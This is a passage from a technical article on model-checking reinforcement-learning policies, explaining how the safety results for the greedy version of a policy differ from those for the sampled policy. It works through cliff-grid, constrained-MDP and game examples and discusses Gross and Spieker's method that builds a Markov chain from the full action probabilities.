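| 2 (along the cliff) | right | right | down |
| 1 (bottom) | start: up | cliff | goal |

Under the greedy policy, the robot reaches the goal after 13 decisions and never falls, so verifying that policy gives a risk of zero.

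Suppose the deployed robot uses an ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1. It takes the greedy action with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks one of the four directions at random. The random pick can also be the greedy direction, so the greedy action has a total probability of 0.925 and each of the others has 0.025. The robot therefore takes a non-greedy action with probability 0.075, not 0.1.

All 13 decisions have the same p, so c = 0.925^13 ≈ 0.363 and the transfer bound is 63.7%. The bound holds for any horizon because a run without deviations ends after 13 decisions.

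Many deviations in this grid have known consequences, so the refined sink construction gives a much narrower interval. A move to the left along the edge leads to a cell that the greedy chain already contains, a move into the outer wall leaves the agent in place, and a move into the cliff is a failure. Only upward moves from row 2 lead to unexplored cells. Sending only these moves to the sink bounds the risk between 22.4% and 46.3%. This interval proves a requirement of at most 50% and refutes one of at most 20%, but does not settle one of at most 30%.

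The exact risk requires one equation for each of the 37 cells that are neither cliff nor goal. Let x(r, k) be the probability that a robot in row r and column k eventually falls. For a cell directly above the cliff, the equation is

x(2, k) = 0.925 × x(2, k+1) + 0.025 × x(3, k) + 0.025 × x(2, k−1) + 0.025

The terms stand for moving right, up, left and down, and the last one has no x because a downward move is certain to end in a fall. At the start, the robot moves up with probability 0.925, falls with probability 0.025 if it moves right, and otherwise stays put:

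x(1, 1) = 0.925 × x(2, 1) + 0.025 + 0.05 × x(1, 1)

The remaining cells follow the same pattern, with x = 0 at the goal. Solving the equations together gives a risk of 22.8% from the start, a little over a third of the transfer bound. A robot in the first cell of row 3 has a risk of only 3.3%, so an accidental move up from the edge makes a fall less likely.

The 22.8% follows from the performance difference lemma. The greedy policy never falls from any safe cell, so a deviation adds risk only if it goes straight over the cliff. This can happen at the start and in the ten cells above the cliff, with probability 0.025 per decision. The sampled robot makes about 9.1 decisions in these eleven cells on average, and 9.1 × 0.025 gives 22.8%. The greedy robot makes exactly 11 decisions there, so the approximation based on its visits gives 27.5%.

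The risk also depends on the greedy actions in states that the greedy robot never visits. In rows 3 and 4, moving right and moving down lead to equally short routes until the robot reaches column 12, so the two actions tie. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fixes a deterministic tie-breaking rule before defining the greedy version of a policy, and the choice of rule affects the risk here. If ties go to "down", a robot that strays upwards soon returns to the edge of the cliff, and the risk rises from 22.8% to 26.0%. The greedy run, the values of p along it and the transfer bound do not change.

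A longer route reduces the risk much more. Suppose the greedy policy goes straight up to the top row, crosses it and comes down in column 12, which takes 17 decisions. Suppose also that its action in rows 2 and 3 is "up" in every column before column 12.

| | Along the cliff | Along the top row |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in a greedy run | 13 | 17 |
| Risk under the greedy policy | 0% | 0% |
| Transfer bound for the sampled policy | 63.7% | 73.4% |
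| Exact risk under the sampled policy | 22.8% | 2.9% |

The transfer bound is higher for the safer route because it counts opportunities to deviate, regardless of where the deviations lead. The bound can show that a risk is low, but not which of two policies is safer. Most of the 2.9% comes from the first decision, when the robot is still next to the cliff.

The textbook uses the grid to compare two training algorithms that explore with the same ε-greedy rule. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest route and sometimes falls because of its random moves. Sarsa takes the random moves into account and learns a longer, safer route through the upper part of the grid. Under the textbook's scoring, the sampled robot on the edge route would fall about 0.30 times per run on average, losing about 30 points. On the top route, it would lose only about 3 points per run to falls, a reduction that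 easily outweighs the four extra moves.

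## Checking which kinds of guarantee are lost

The transfer bound limits how much the failure probability can change when the deployed policy samples its actions. This helps if the requirement leaves room for a change, for example if the greedy policy's risk is 1% and the requirement allows 5%. A claim that failure is impossible leaves no room, and other requirements concern average costs or adaptive opponents. Depending on the property, a greedy result can make the deployed policy look better or worse than it is, or be uninformative.

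### Impossibility depends on the support

A machine is either running or broken. The action "continue" keeps it running, and "override" breaks it. A trained softmax policy chooses "continue" with probability 0.999999, so its greedy version always continues and never breaks the machine. As at the warehouse crossing, the claim that the machine can't break is false for the sampled policy, however small further training makes the probability of an override.

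Softmax gives every available action a positive probability, so the sampled policy can produce any sequence of states and actions that is possible in the MDP. Failure is impossible for the sampled policy only if no policy can fail, which means that Pmax, the maximum failure probability over all policies, is zero.

A softmax policy gives every action a positive probability, so a verifier can check whether it can ever fail by searching the MDP for any path to failure, without loading the network. The result is the same for every softmax policy, trained or untrained. If a study reports that a trained policy makes failure impossible in an environment where other policies can fail, the verified policy must have given some actions zero probability, and it was probably the greedy version.

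The policy's support can exclude some actions, even though softmax is mathematically positive for all of them. Some systems use an action mask, which gives forbidden actions a probability of exactly zero. Rounding can also produce zeros. In 32-bit arithmetic, a typical softmax routine returns exactly zero for an action whose score is more than about 104 below the highest. Few policies have gaps this large, and a proof that relied on them would have to confirm them in every reachable state.

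### Small risks over an unlimited horizon

Replacing "impossible" with a probability limit helps only if the requirement also has a suitable horizon. Suppose the sampled policy breaks the machine with probability 0.001 at each decision, and nothing else ends the run. The probability that the machine is still running after k decisions is 0.999^k, which is 99% after 10, 37% after 1,000 and less than 0.01% after 10,000. This approaches zero as k grows, so P(◇ broken), the probability that the machine eventually breaks, is 1 under the sampled policy, compared with 0 under the greedy policy.

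The same thing happens in larger models. Suppose that from every state a run can enter, the policy fails within the next n decisions with probability at least q > 0. The probability of surviving m blocks of n decisions is then at most (1 − q)^m, which approaches zero as m grows. A softmax policy in a finite MDP always has such a q for some n if failure remains reachable from all of these states. This would explain why sampling raised the collision probability from 0 to 1 for one policy that Gross and Spieker trained, since their property had no step limit.

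A probability of 1 does not show how soon the failure comes. If the machine broke with probability one in a million per decision, P(◇ broken) would still be 1, but the average time to failure would rise from 1,000 decisions to a million. For systems that run indefinitely, the average time to failure or the risk over a stated period is more useful than the eventual probability.

The result is different if a run can also end in success. If each decision leads to failure with probability f and to the goal with probability g, the run eventually fails with probability f / (f + g). At the warehouse crossing, this gives the same 6.25% as before. But if the robot returns to the crossing after each successful delivery, the risk accumulates again, and by the eleventh delivery the robot is more likely than not to have collided.

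With a fixed horizon, verifying the greedy policy can overstate or understate the deployed policy's risk. Suppose one action causes a collision 10% of the time and the other is harmless, and the deployed policy takes the risky one with probability 0.6. Over one decision, the greedy policy's risk is 10% and the deployed policy's is 6%. If the limit is 8%, the verifier rejects the greedy policy although the deployed policy meets the requirement.

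### Claims of eventual success

The greedy result often understates the probability that the deployed system eventually reaches its goal. Suppose a robot moves between two rooms, each with an exit to the goal. In both rooms, the policy assigns probability 0.9 to entering the other room and 0.1 to taking the exit. The greedy robot always changes rooms, so it reaches the goal with probability 0. The sampling robot reaches it with probability 1, after 10 decisions on average.

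The turning loops that Amir and colleagues found in their navigation robot are of this kind. They checked for loops because the more natural requirement, that the robot eventually makes progress towards its target, was hard to encode without a map.

A success probability of 1 under sampling is also weak evidence that the policy is good. In a finite model, a softmax policy reaches the goal with probability 1 whenever the goal remains reachable from every state the robot can enter. This condition doesn't depend on the trained probabilities, so an untrained network would satisfy it too. The robot can also take a very long time to reach the goal. If leaving a loop takes five non-greedy actions in a row, each with probability 0.1, the robot needs about 111,000 decisions on average. The probability of meeting a deadline, such as reaching the goal within 200 decisions, does depend on the trained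 probabilities.

Suppose each room also has a trapdoor, a dead end that the sampled policy enters with probability 0.02, so that the probability of entering the other room falls to 0.88. The robot now reaches the goal with probability 0.1 / 0.12, or about 83%, and falls through a trapdoor in the remaining 17% of runs. The greedy policy does neither, so its result underestimates the sampled policy's chance of success and overestimates its safety. If the greedy robot went straight to the exit instead, its success probability would be 1, which would overestimate the success of a sampling robot that can still fall.

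### Limits on average cost

Some policies need to be random because of a limit on an average cost. A constrained MDP has one reward to maximise and one or more expected costs that must stay within limits. Much of the theory comes from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman.

A minimal example has one state and two actions. The costly action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the other action has neither. A policy that takes the costly action with probability p has an average reward of p and an average cost of p. If the limit on the average cost is 0.6, the best policy uses p = 0.6. Its greedy version always takes the costly action, so its cost is 1 and it breaks the limit. If the limit is 0.4, the best policy uses p = 0.4. Its greedy version never takes the costly action, so verifying it gives a cost of 0, although the deployed policy's cost is 0.4. If training had overshot slightly and produced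 p = 0.45, the deployed policy would break the limit, but verifying the greedy version would still give a cost of 0.

Cost limits can make randomness necessary. Let x(s, a) be the share of decisions in which the policy is in state s and takes action a. The average reward is the sum of x(s, a) times the reward of a in s, and the average cost has the same form, so both are linear in these shares. The possible sets of shares form a many-sided shape whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A linear function always reaches its maximum at a corner, so an MDP without cost limits has an optimal deterministic policy. A cost limit removes the part of the shape on one side of a plane. The best remaining point may then lie where the plane crosses an edge between two corners, and that point represents a mixture of two deterministic policies.

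Each limit adds one such cut, so little randomness is needed. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with K limits on long-run average costs, an optimal policy needs to randomise in at most K states. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and that every deterministic policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states. With one limit, randomising in a single state is enough. Most of the randomness in a softmax policy that is random everywhere comes from training, but replacing the necessary random choice with a greedy one can still break the limit.

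The direction of the error can depend on where runs start. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example with two states, left and right. A robot that starts on the right earns 1 point on each of two scores. A robot that starts on the left can stay and earn nothing, or move right, which adds 1 to the main score and subtracts 1 from the second. The second score must average at least 0, and in the simplest version only the first decision counts.

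| Share of runs that start on the left | Best probability of moving right | Second score, best policy | Second score, greedy version | Main score, best policy | Main score, greedy version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2/3 | 0 | −0.2 (breaks the limit) | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 1/4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In the second row, the greedy version meets the limit with room to spare but loses half of the main score.

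Developers may still want a deterministic policy. The blog post cites accountability and reproducibility, and *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) mentions medical decisions, where users may prefer a slightly worse deterministic policy to an optimal random one. But as both examples show, taking a random policy's most probable action is a poor way to get one, so the developer has to search among deterministic policies directly. Finding the best one is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every case efficiently), but *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives an efficient way to approximate it for several kinds of limit.

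A stricter limit can also remove the need for randomness. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) requires the limit to hold after every possible history and proves that an optimal deterministic policy then exists. Under this rule, a policy cannot offset a branch that exceeds the limit with one that stays below it, so a mixture is acceptable only if every branch is. Choosing the branch with the highest reward therefore gives at least as much reward as the mixture. With a limit of 0.6 in the two-action example, the costly action would be unacceptable because taking it incurs a cost of 1.

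### When the sampled policy meets the limit and the greedy one does not

The reverse mismatch, where a policy is trained by sampling but deployed deterministically, also matters for constraints, because training usually measures them on sampled runs. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, studied a heavy-duty hybrid powertrain whose battery must end each trip at a charge of 55% ± 0.2 percentage points. Training samples the engine power and other continuous settings, but the deployed controller uses their means. They report that under their earlier training method, the penalty for missing the target band shrank towards zero once the sampled runs met it, while the deterministic controller's final charge moved outside the band.

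When the final charge is a curved function of the actions, removing random fluctuations from the actions can shift the average final charge. Suppose steady engine power would leave the battery at 55.5%, and fluctuations waste charge in proportion to their squares. If many small random fluctuations together waste about 0.5 percentage points, sampled runs end close to 55.0%, well inside the band. The deterministic controller has no fluctuations, so it ends at 55.5%, 0.3 points above the upper limit.

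Rownak and colleagues prove a bound on this effect:

deterministic violation ≤ average sampled violation + ½ × C × total variance of the actions

Here C is an upper limit on the curvature. In the illustration, C is 2 and the total variance is 0.5, so the bound permits a violation of about 0.5 points. The actual violation is 0.3. If the final charge is a linear function of the actions, C is zero and the deterministic violation is at most the average sampled violation. The bound holds only if the engine's on-off sequence stays the same, so it does not cover a greedy policy that switches differently. Rownak and colleagues stress that the theorem is about what a sampled test can certify and does not show that a large violation will occur. In a representative training run of their revised method, the deterministic controller ended inside the band on all six driving cycles for all 32 combinations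 of priorities tested.

### Policies that cannot see the whole state

A memoryless policy, which acts only on its current sensor readings, may be unable to distinguish two states that need different actions. If the policy is deterministic, it takes the same action in both states and is wrong in at least one of them. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) shows that in such problems the best memoryless stochastic policy can be arbitrarily better than the best memoryless deterministic one.

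Their example has two states that look identical to the agent and two actions, A and B. In one state, A earns a payoff and moves the agent to the other state, while B loses the same amount and leaves the agent where it is. In the other state, the effects of A and B are swapped. An agent that always chooses A earns at most one payoff before it reaches the state where A loses, and then it loses on every step. An agent that chooses A and B with equal probability breaks even on average. Multiplying the payoffs by any factor multiplies the gap between the two agents' average payoffs by the same factor.

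The greedy result can be far too pessimistic even when the trained policy is not perfectly balanced. If the policy chooses A with probability 0.6 and the payoffs are 1 and −1, its average payoff in the long run is −(1 − 2 × 0.6)², a loss of 0.04 points per step. The greedy version loses 1 point per step. A verifier who checked the greedy version against a loss limit of 0.1 points per step would reject the policy, even though the deployed policy meets that limit.

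Sampling doesn't always help. If the same action is correct in both states, sampling only adds mistakes. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) gives an example with two possible environments in which all memoryless policies do badly, whether or not they randomise. The best deterministic memoryless policy keeps following the same path and reaches the goal in only one of the environments, so its expected return is about half that of the optimal policy, which visits both possible goals.

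Memory can help more than randomness. In the example by Singh and colleagues, an agent that alternates between A and B makes at most one mistake, but it has to remember its last action. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) notes that randomised policies have an advantage most often when they have much less memory than the optimal policy.

The model also has to keep the two states separate while giving the policy only what its sensors would report. If a verifier merges the states because they look identical, the model no longer shows which action is right in each, and including the action probabilities will not restore that information.

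### Opponents who adapt

An opponent who learns from past rounds can exploit a predictable policy. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move with probability 1/3 breaks even on average against every opponent. Suppose a trained policy plays rock with probability 0.34 and the other moves with probability 0.33 each. The best strategy against it is to always play paper, which wins 34% of rounds and loses 33%, so the policy loses 0.01 points per round on average. Its greedy version always plays rock, so it loses a full point per round to the same strategy.

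In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), Littman tested this difference in a simplified soccer game on a 20-square grid. Both players choose their moves at the same time, and the game executes them in random order. A defender who can predict the attacker's move can block it indefinitely. Littman trained two deterministic policies with Q-learning and two probabilistic ones with minimax-Q, a method that optimizes against the worst-case opponent. He then kept each policy fixed and trained a challenger to beat it.

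| Share of games won | Q-learning (two policies) | Minimax-Q (two policies) |
|---|---|---|
| Against a random opponent | 99.4% and 99.5% | 99.3% and 99.3% |
| Against a hand-built opponent | 26.1% and 76.3% | 48.1% and 53.7% |
| Against a trained challenger | 0.0% and 0.0% | 35.0% and 37.5% |

The policy that did best against the hand-built opponent lost every game against its challenger, so a test or proof with a fixed opponent can miss this weakness. The experiment does not isolate the effect of sampling, because the two training methods differ in other ways and Littman did not test greedy versions of the minimax-Q policies.

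Playing the most probable action can also improve a strategy. Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh studied this, which they call purification, in large games with hidden information, such as poker. Programs for these games often solve a smaller, simplified game and play its solution in the full one. Purification can make that solution play significantly better in the full game, perhaps because some of the low probabilities are artefacts of the simplification. The greedy result is therefore reliably pessimistic only for a policy that is close to the best mixed strategy in the game it will actually play.

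The model must also have each side choose without seeing the other's move. If the verifier lets the opponent choose after the policy has drawn its action, the opponent can beat even uniform play every time. Littman notes that in games with alternating turns, such as backgammon, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as the best probabilistic one, so a policy does not need to be unpredictable there.

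### Checks on the network alone

A check that a network "never turns towards a near obstacle" usually shows only that the network never ranks such a turn highest. If the robot samples its actions, the check guarantees only that the probability of such a turn is at most one half at each decision.

The verifier can limit the forbidden action's probability by requiring a margin between its score and the highest score. If the action's score is always at least m below the highest, softmax gives it a probability of at most 1 / (1 + e^m). At the warehouse crossing, the left turn's score is 1.95 below the highest, so the limit is 12.5%, and its actual probability is 10%. Guaranteeing a probability below 0.1% requires a margin of about 6.9. A network verifier can check the margin condition without encoding softmax, because the condition only compares raw scores.

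Even then, the guarantee covers only one decision. If the robot makes 100 decisions near obstacles, a limit of 0.1% per decision keeps the probability of at least one forbidden turn below 10%.

For continuous actions, these checks usually concern the network's output value. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses such conditions for a robot that navigates without a map. One requires the measured distance to an obstacle ahead, minus 0.17, to be at least 0.015 times the forward output. According to the paper, the conditions do not guarantee absolute safety, because the robot can move too freely.

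Sampling would weaken a condition of this kind further. If the obstacle is at a distance of 0.18, the forward output may be at most 0.01 / 0.015, or about 0.67. A network with an output of 0.6 passes, but if the deployed policy samples from a normal distribution with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.1, about 25% of draws exceed the limit. To cover the sampled policy, the verifier has to include the distribution's spread in the condition. Violations will still be possible unless the distribution is truncated, because a normal distribution has no maximum.

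### The direction of error by property

| Property checked on the greedy policy | Error when the deployed policy samples | What would restore the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Failure is impossible | Optimistic | Remove every action that can lead to failure from the support, or show that no policy can fail |
| Failure stays below a limit, with no time limit | Often optimistic; the true probability may be 1 | A stated horizon or failure rate, calculated with the action probabilities |
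| Failure within k decisions stays below a limit | Either direction | A transfer bound that leaves enough room, or the full action probabilities |
| The system eventually reaches its goal | Pessimistic if the greedy policy loops; optimistic if sampling can lead to a dead end | The sampled success probability within a deadline |
| Average cost stays within a limit | Either direction | The expected cost of the sampled policy, or a policy optimised to be deterministic and deployed that way |
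| Performance when the policy cannot see the whole state | Often pessimistic if identical-looking states need different actions | A model that keeps these states separate and includes the action probabilities, or a policy with memory |
| Worst result against an adaptive opponent | Pessimistic if the policy is close to the best mixed strategy | A worst-case calculation in which the opponent cannot see the draw |
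| The network never ranks an unsafe action first | Uninformative about how often it occurs | A proven score margin and a limit on the number of decisions; for continuous actions, a condition that includes the spread |

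## Building the model with the full action probabilities

If the environment has finitely many states and actions, a verifier can put the policy's action probabilities into the Markov chain and let the model checker compute the sampled policy's risk, rather than infer it from a greedy result. Gross and Spieker presented a method for this in 2024 and compared it with greedy verification on the same trained networks.

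### From action probabilities to a Markov chain

The method has three steps:

1. Starting from the initial state, the builder queries the policy for its whole distribution and adds every state that an action with a probability above zero can lead to. It repeats this for each new state. The result is still an MDP, but it contains only actions that the policy might take.
2. In each state, the builder multiplies every transition probability by the probability of the action it belongs to, and adds up the products that lead to the same next state. This turns the MDP into a Markov chain.
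3. Storm computes the probability of the property on that chain.

The second step uses the following formula:

P(s, s′) = sum over actions a of π(a | s) × Tr(s, a, s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and Tr(s, a, s′) is the probability that the environment then moves to s′.

Gross and Spieker illustrate it with four positions, A to D, and three actions: up, down and doing nothing. In A, the policy goes up with probability 0.3, down with probability 0.7, and does nothing with probability 0. Going up leads to B with probability 0.2 and to C with probability 0.8. Going down leads to C with probability 0.4 and to D with probability 0.6.

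| Move | By going up | By going down | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| A to C | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.52 |
| A to D | 0 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.42 |

The greedy policy always goes down, so its chain has no transition from A to B. If B were a failure, the greedy check would miss a 6% risk at the first decision. The greedy chain also moves to C with probability 0.4 instead of 0.52, and to D with probability 0.6 instead of 0.42.

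The formula does not cover cases where the network can select an action that is unavailable in the current state. When the greedy action is unavailable, COOL-MC takes the first available action in alphabetical order, as Gross explains in his study of policies whose weights a language model writes. A system that samples could apply the same fallback to each draw, or it could set the unavailable action's probability to zero and rescale the others. Suppose the forklift lane at the warehouse crossing is closed and the robot cannot turn left. The alphabetical fallback would add the left turn's probability of 0.1 to going ahead, giving 0.8 for going ahead and 0.2 for waiting. Rescaling would give about 0.78 and 0.22. The chain must use the same rule as the deployed system.

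### Greedy and sampled results for the same networks

Gross and Spieker trained one PPO policy in each of three simplified games. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road, and an episode ends when the chicken is hit by a car or reaches the other side. In Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall while objects fall. In Avoidance, an agent shares a grid with two moving obstacles. For each property, they built the greedy chain, the chain with the full action probabilities, and the whole MDP without a policy.

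| Property | Greedy policy | Stochastic policy | Whole MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: the chicken reaches the other side | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Freeway: the chicken turns back after entering the road | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Crazy Climber: the player eventually collides | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Avoidance: the agent collides within 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.0 |

The last column is a bound over all policies, so it does not describe the trained ones.

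The Crazy Climber result shows that a greedy check can misstate a probability by the largest possible amount, but not that the sampled policy plays badly. Collisions could still be rare, because the property has no time limit and Gross and Spieker do not report the risk per decision. The only hint is the training reward, which averaged about 76 points per episode, with one point for each level climbed. If a collision ended the episode, this suggests that collisions were not immediate.

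Gross and Spieker could have reused the chain to compute a more informative property, such as the probability of a collision within 100 steps or the average number of steps before one. This would have taken little extra time, because they describe the time for model checking as negligible compared with the time for building the chain. In 2022, Gross and colleagues reported such an average for a greedy policy, about 471 steps before a collision in the 10 × 10 version of the Avoidance grid.

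The other three rows agree as printed. However, three of the four rows give only one decimal place, so the two Freeway policies could differ by several percentage points and both still appear as 0.7. The Avoidance results have two decimals, so they can differ by at most about one point.

The greedy and sampled policies for Avoidance probably behave very differently, although both collide within 100 steps in about 84% of runs. The whole model has 15,625 states, or 25³, the number of ways to place an agent and two obstacles on a 5 × 5 grid. The greedy chain has only 625, or 25², the number of ways to place two obstacles while the agent stays in one cell. The greedy agent therefore presumably never moves, whereas the sampled one can reach every cell. A developer could not have predicted the similar risk from the greedy result alone, and would have to run both checks again after changing the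 grid or the horizon.

Something similar could also explain the Crazy Climber numbers. The greedy chain has exactly a fifth of the states, which would happen if the player could stand in five positions and the greedy player stayed in one where nothing hits it. Sampling would sometimes move the player out of that position. Gross and Spieker do not describe how the greedy player behaves, so this is only a plausible explanation.

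The comparison shows that a complete reversal between greedy and sampled results can happen with an ordinary PPO policy, and that close agreement can happen too. It cannot show how often the results agree in general, because it covers only three policies on small games, each trained with a single random seed, and the two Freeway rows come from the same network.

### Why the exact check took so long

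| Property | Greedy chain | Chain with full probabilities | Whole MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: other side | 123 states, 340 transitions, 2.5 s | 496 states, 2,000 transitions, 11 s | 496 states, 2,800 transitions, 0.06 s |
| Freeway: turning back | 21 states, 36 transitions, 0.5 s | 272 states, 1,120 transitions, 6 s | 272 states, 1,552 transitions, 0.07 s |
| Crazy Climber | 8,192 states, 32,768 transitions, 146 s | 40,960 states, 270,336 transitions, 1,313 s | 40,960 states, 385,024 transitions, 0.4 s |
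| Avoidance | 625 states, 8,698 transitions, 1.5 s | 15,625 states, 892,165 transitions, 1,325 s | 15,625 states, 1,529,185 transitions, 2.0 s |

Including the action probabilities made the Crazy Climber check nine times slower and the Avoidance check almost 900 times slower. Both still finished in about 22 minutes, which is reasonable for a result about the policy that samples its actions.

Most of that time was probably avoidable. Storm built and checked the whole Crazy Climber MDP in 0.4 seconds, although it has more transitions than the chain that took 1,313 seconds. The chain took longer because its builder has to query the network and assemble the transitions at every state. Gross and Spieker do not break down the time, but they expect a better building process to speed up the method.

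For a softmax policy, Storm can instead build the whole MDP first. The verifier can then run the network on all the states in large batches and apply the formula to the stored transitions. This produces the same chain because the policy gives every action a positive probability. The Crazy Climber network has two layers of 1,024 neurons, and an ordinary computer can evaluate a network of that size on 40,960 states in seconds. However, the whole MDP has to fit in memory.

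One build also works for several temperatures. Changing the temperature of a softmax policy changes its action probabilities but not which states and transitions the model contains. A verifier who stores the network's scores can recompute the probabilities for each temperature and rerun Storm without querying the network again.

### What happens to the saving in space

Studies that use COOL-MC often give the smaller size of the resulting model as a reason for checking a trained policy instead of the whole MDP. In Gross's platelet study, the chain used to compute the probability of running out of stock has 5,209 states, against 1,684,220 in the full MDP, a reduction of over 99.6%. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) similarly argues that the chain for a policy that chooses drug and fluid doses in intensive care can remain small enough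 to verify even when the full MDP is too large.

Both studies define the policy as deterministic, and the reduction in model size depends on that. With a softmax policy, the number of states is no longer reduced, as the equal state counts in the last two columns of the table show. Gross and Spieker write that the whole MDP has more states than the other two models and would run out of memory sooner, but their figures support this only for transitions.

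The chain can have fewer transitions than the MDP even when the policy rules nothing out, because it merges transitions between the same two states. In the example with positions A to D, going up and going down can both lead to C, which the MDP stores as two transitions and the chain stores as one. In the four comparisons, the chain with full probabilities had 58% to 72% as many transitions as the whole MDP. This saves memory, but only by a constant factor, so it will rarely make an intractable model tractable.

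The full MDP for the 10 × 10 Avoidance grid in the 2022 COOL-MC paper has 118.6 million transitions. If the chain for a softmax policy had 58% as many, as on the smaller grid, it would have roughly 69 million. Gross and colleagues could check a greedy chain of 52 million transitions on their laptop but not one of 89 million, so it is unclear whether they could have checked the softmax chain.

A policy's chain never has more states or transitions than the MDP it comes from, so a team that has checked the full MDP probably has enough memory to check the sampled policy too. Gross checked the full platelet MDP, which has 20.4 million transitions, to find the lowest possible probability of running out of stock. Checking a softmax policy would also require evaluating the network on up to 1.7 million states, about 320 times as many as in the greedy chain.

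The model shrinks again if the policy gives many actions a probability of exactly zero. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, use this to check text generation, where each step has thousands of possible tokens (words or parts of words). They keep only the most probable tokens at each step, up to a set number and a set total probability. The result applies to a generator with the same cut-off. If the deployed generator can also draw the omitted tokens, the verified policy still differs from the deployed one, though less than a greedy version would.

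### Later studies

No larger comparison of greedy and sampled results appears to have followed as of October 2026. The closest successor is *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross, 2025), which applies the same formula to policies trained with REINFORCE. Half of the policies are ordinary neural networks. The other half are quantum circuits, simulated on an ordinary computer, whose measurements produce the action probabilities.

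| Probability | Ordinary policy | Quantum policy | States | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reaches the goal | 0.7 | 0.621 | 496 | 2,080 |
| Frozen Lake: reaches the goal | 0.04 | 0.03 | 17 | 48 |
| Frozen Lake: enters the water along a specified route | 0.061 | 0.124 | 8 | 18 |
| Ski: reaches the goal | 0.45 | 0.437 | 7 | 12 |

In each row, the two policies have chains of the same size, which Gross attributes to their full support. The Freeway chain has 496 states, as it did for the PPO policy in 2024. These results support the conclusion about space, but they come from the same line of research and from small models.

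Gross did not compute greedy results for these policies, so the study doesn't show how often the two kinds of check agree, but it does show how sensitive the results can be to the action probabilities. He added simulated hardware noise to the circuits, which changes the probabilities but not the environment. Most noise made the policies worse, but a low level of one type raised the quantum policy's success in Ski to 27% above the ordinary policy's.

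Most later work has returned to a single action per state, including Gross's platelet, sepsis and bridge studies and his work on networks written by language models. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) fixes random seeds to make its policies deterministic, because the software that ran the models gave no access to their token probabilities. The paper mentions exact checking of stochastic language-model policies as a possible extension.

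Nobody has run a larger comparison, perhaps partly for lack of common test problems. Marzari and colleagues report that verification over several decisions still has no standardised benchmarks and that scalability is its main bottleneck.

### Checking the finished chain

Two simple tests can catch errors in how the builder handled the probabilities. The probabilities of all transitions out of a state must add up to 1. If they add up to less, the builder has probably lost the probability of an unavailable action. For a softmax policy without a mask, the chain should have as many states as the whole MDP built for the same property. A much smaller chain suggests that the builder followed only the greedy action or dropped improbable ones.

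The computed probability should also match a simulation of the deployed policy, within sampling error. Gross and Spieker's Freeway policy earns one point for each crossing, so its average reward is the share of successful episodes. That share was 0.78 over 100 training episodes, while Storm computed 0.7. If the true probability is 0.7, the standard error over 100 episodes is about 4.6 percentage points, so the 8-point gap is a little under two standard errors. The policy may also still have been changing during those episodes. Simulating the final policy for 10,000 episodes would reduce the standard error to about half a point and make an error in the chain much easier to detect.

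### Where the method applies

The method works for any network size because the builder uses only the network's outputs. However, the action probabilities must depend only on the current state. If a policy stores earlier observations, its action probabilities can differ at the same position, so each state of the chain would have to include the contents of the memory. For a recurrent network, which carries a list of continuous numbers from one decision to the next, this usually produces far too many states. Marzari and colleagues list verifying such policies as an open problem.

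States and actions must also be discrete. A robot with a continuous position and steering angle has infinitely many states and actions, and rounding them to a grid gives an exact result only for the rounded system.

Finally, the verifier needs the environment's transition probabilities. The 6.25% collision risk at the warehouse crossing is based on the assumption that half of all left turns end in a collision. If the true share were 60%, the risk would be 7.5%, even though the policy had not changed. Storm's result is exact for the model it receives, so an error in the model carries over to the result.

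## Bounding or estimating the risk when the exact model cannot be built

When the exact chain cannot be built, a verifier can still bound the stochastic policy's risk by abstraction or estimate it by statistical testing. Abstraction groups the continuous states into regions and computes an upper bound on the risk that holds for every state in a region. Statistical testing runs the deployed policy many times and counts the failures.

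Abstraction is worth trying when the network is small, the horizon is short, the environment's equations are known, and the requirement must hold from every starting state. In most other cases, testing is the only practical choice.

### From regions to an interval MDP

Bacci and Parker's 2022 method covers continuous states and a fixed list of actions. It assumes that each action has a single, known outcome, so all the randomness comes from the policy.

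Suppose the warehouse robot can stop at slightly different positions at the crossing. The network's scores, and therefore the action probabilities, vary a little with position. The verifier treats all these positions as one region and looks for the lowest and highest probability of each action within it.

The first step is to bound the scores. Most neurons in such a network compute y = max(x, 0), a function known as ReLU. A mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, can represent this exactly with one extra variable d that is either 0 or 1:

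y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ M × d, y ≤ x + M × (1 − d)

M is a constant larger than the size of any value x can take. The constraints force y to equal x when d is 1 and 0 when d is 0. With one such variable d per neuron, a solver can find the lowest score l and the highest score u that each action receives in the region.

Softmax is not linear, so the verifier applies it afterwards, to the extreme scores. An action's probability is highest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible:

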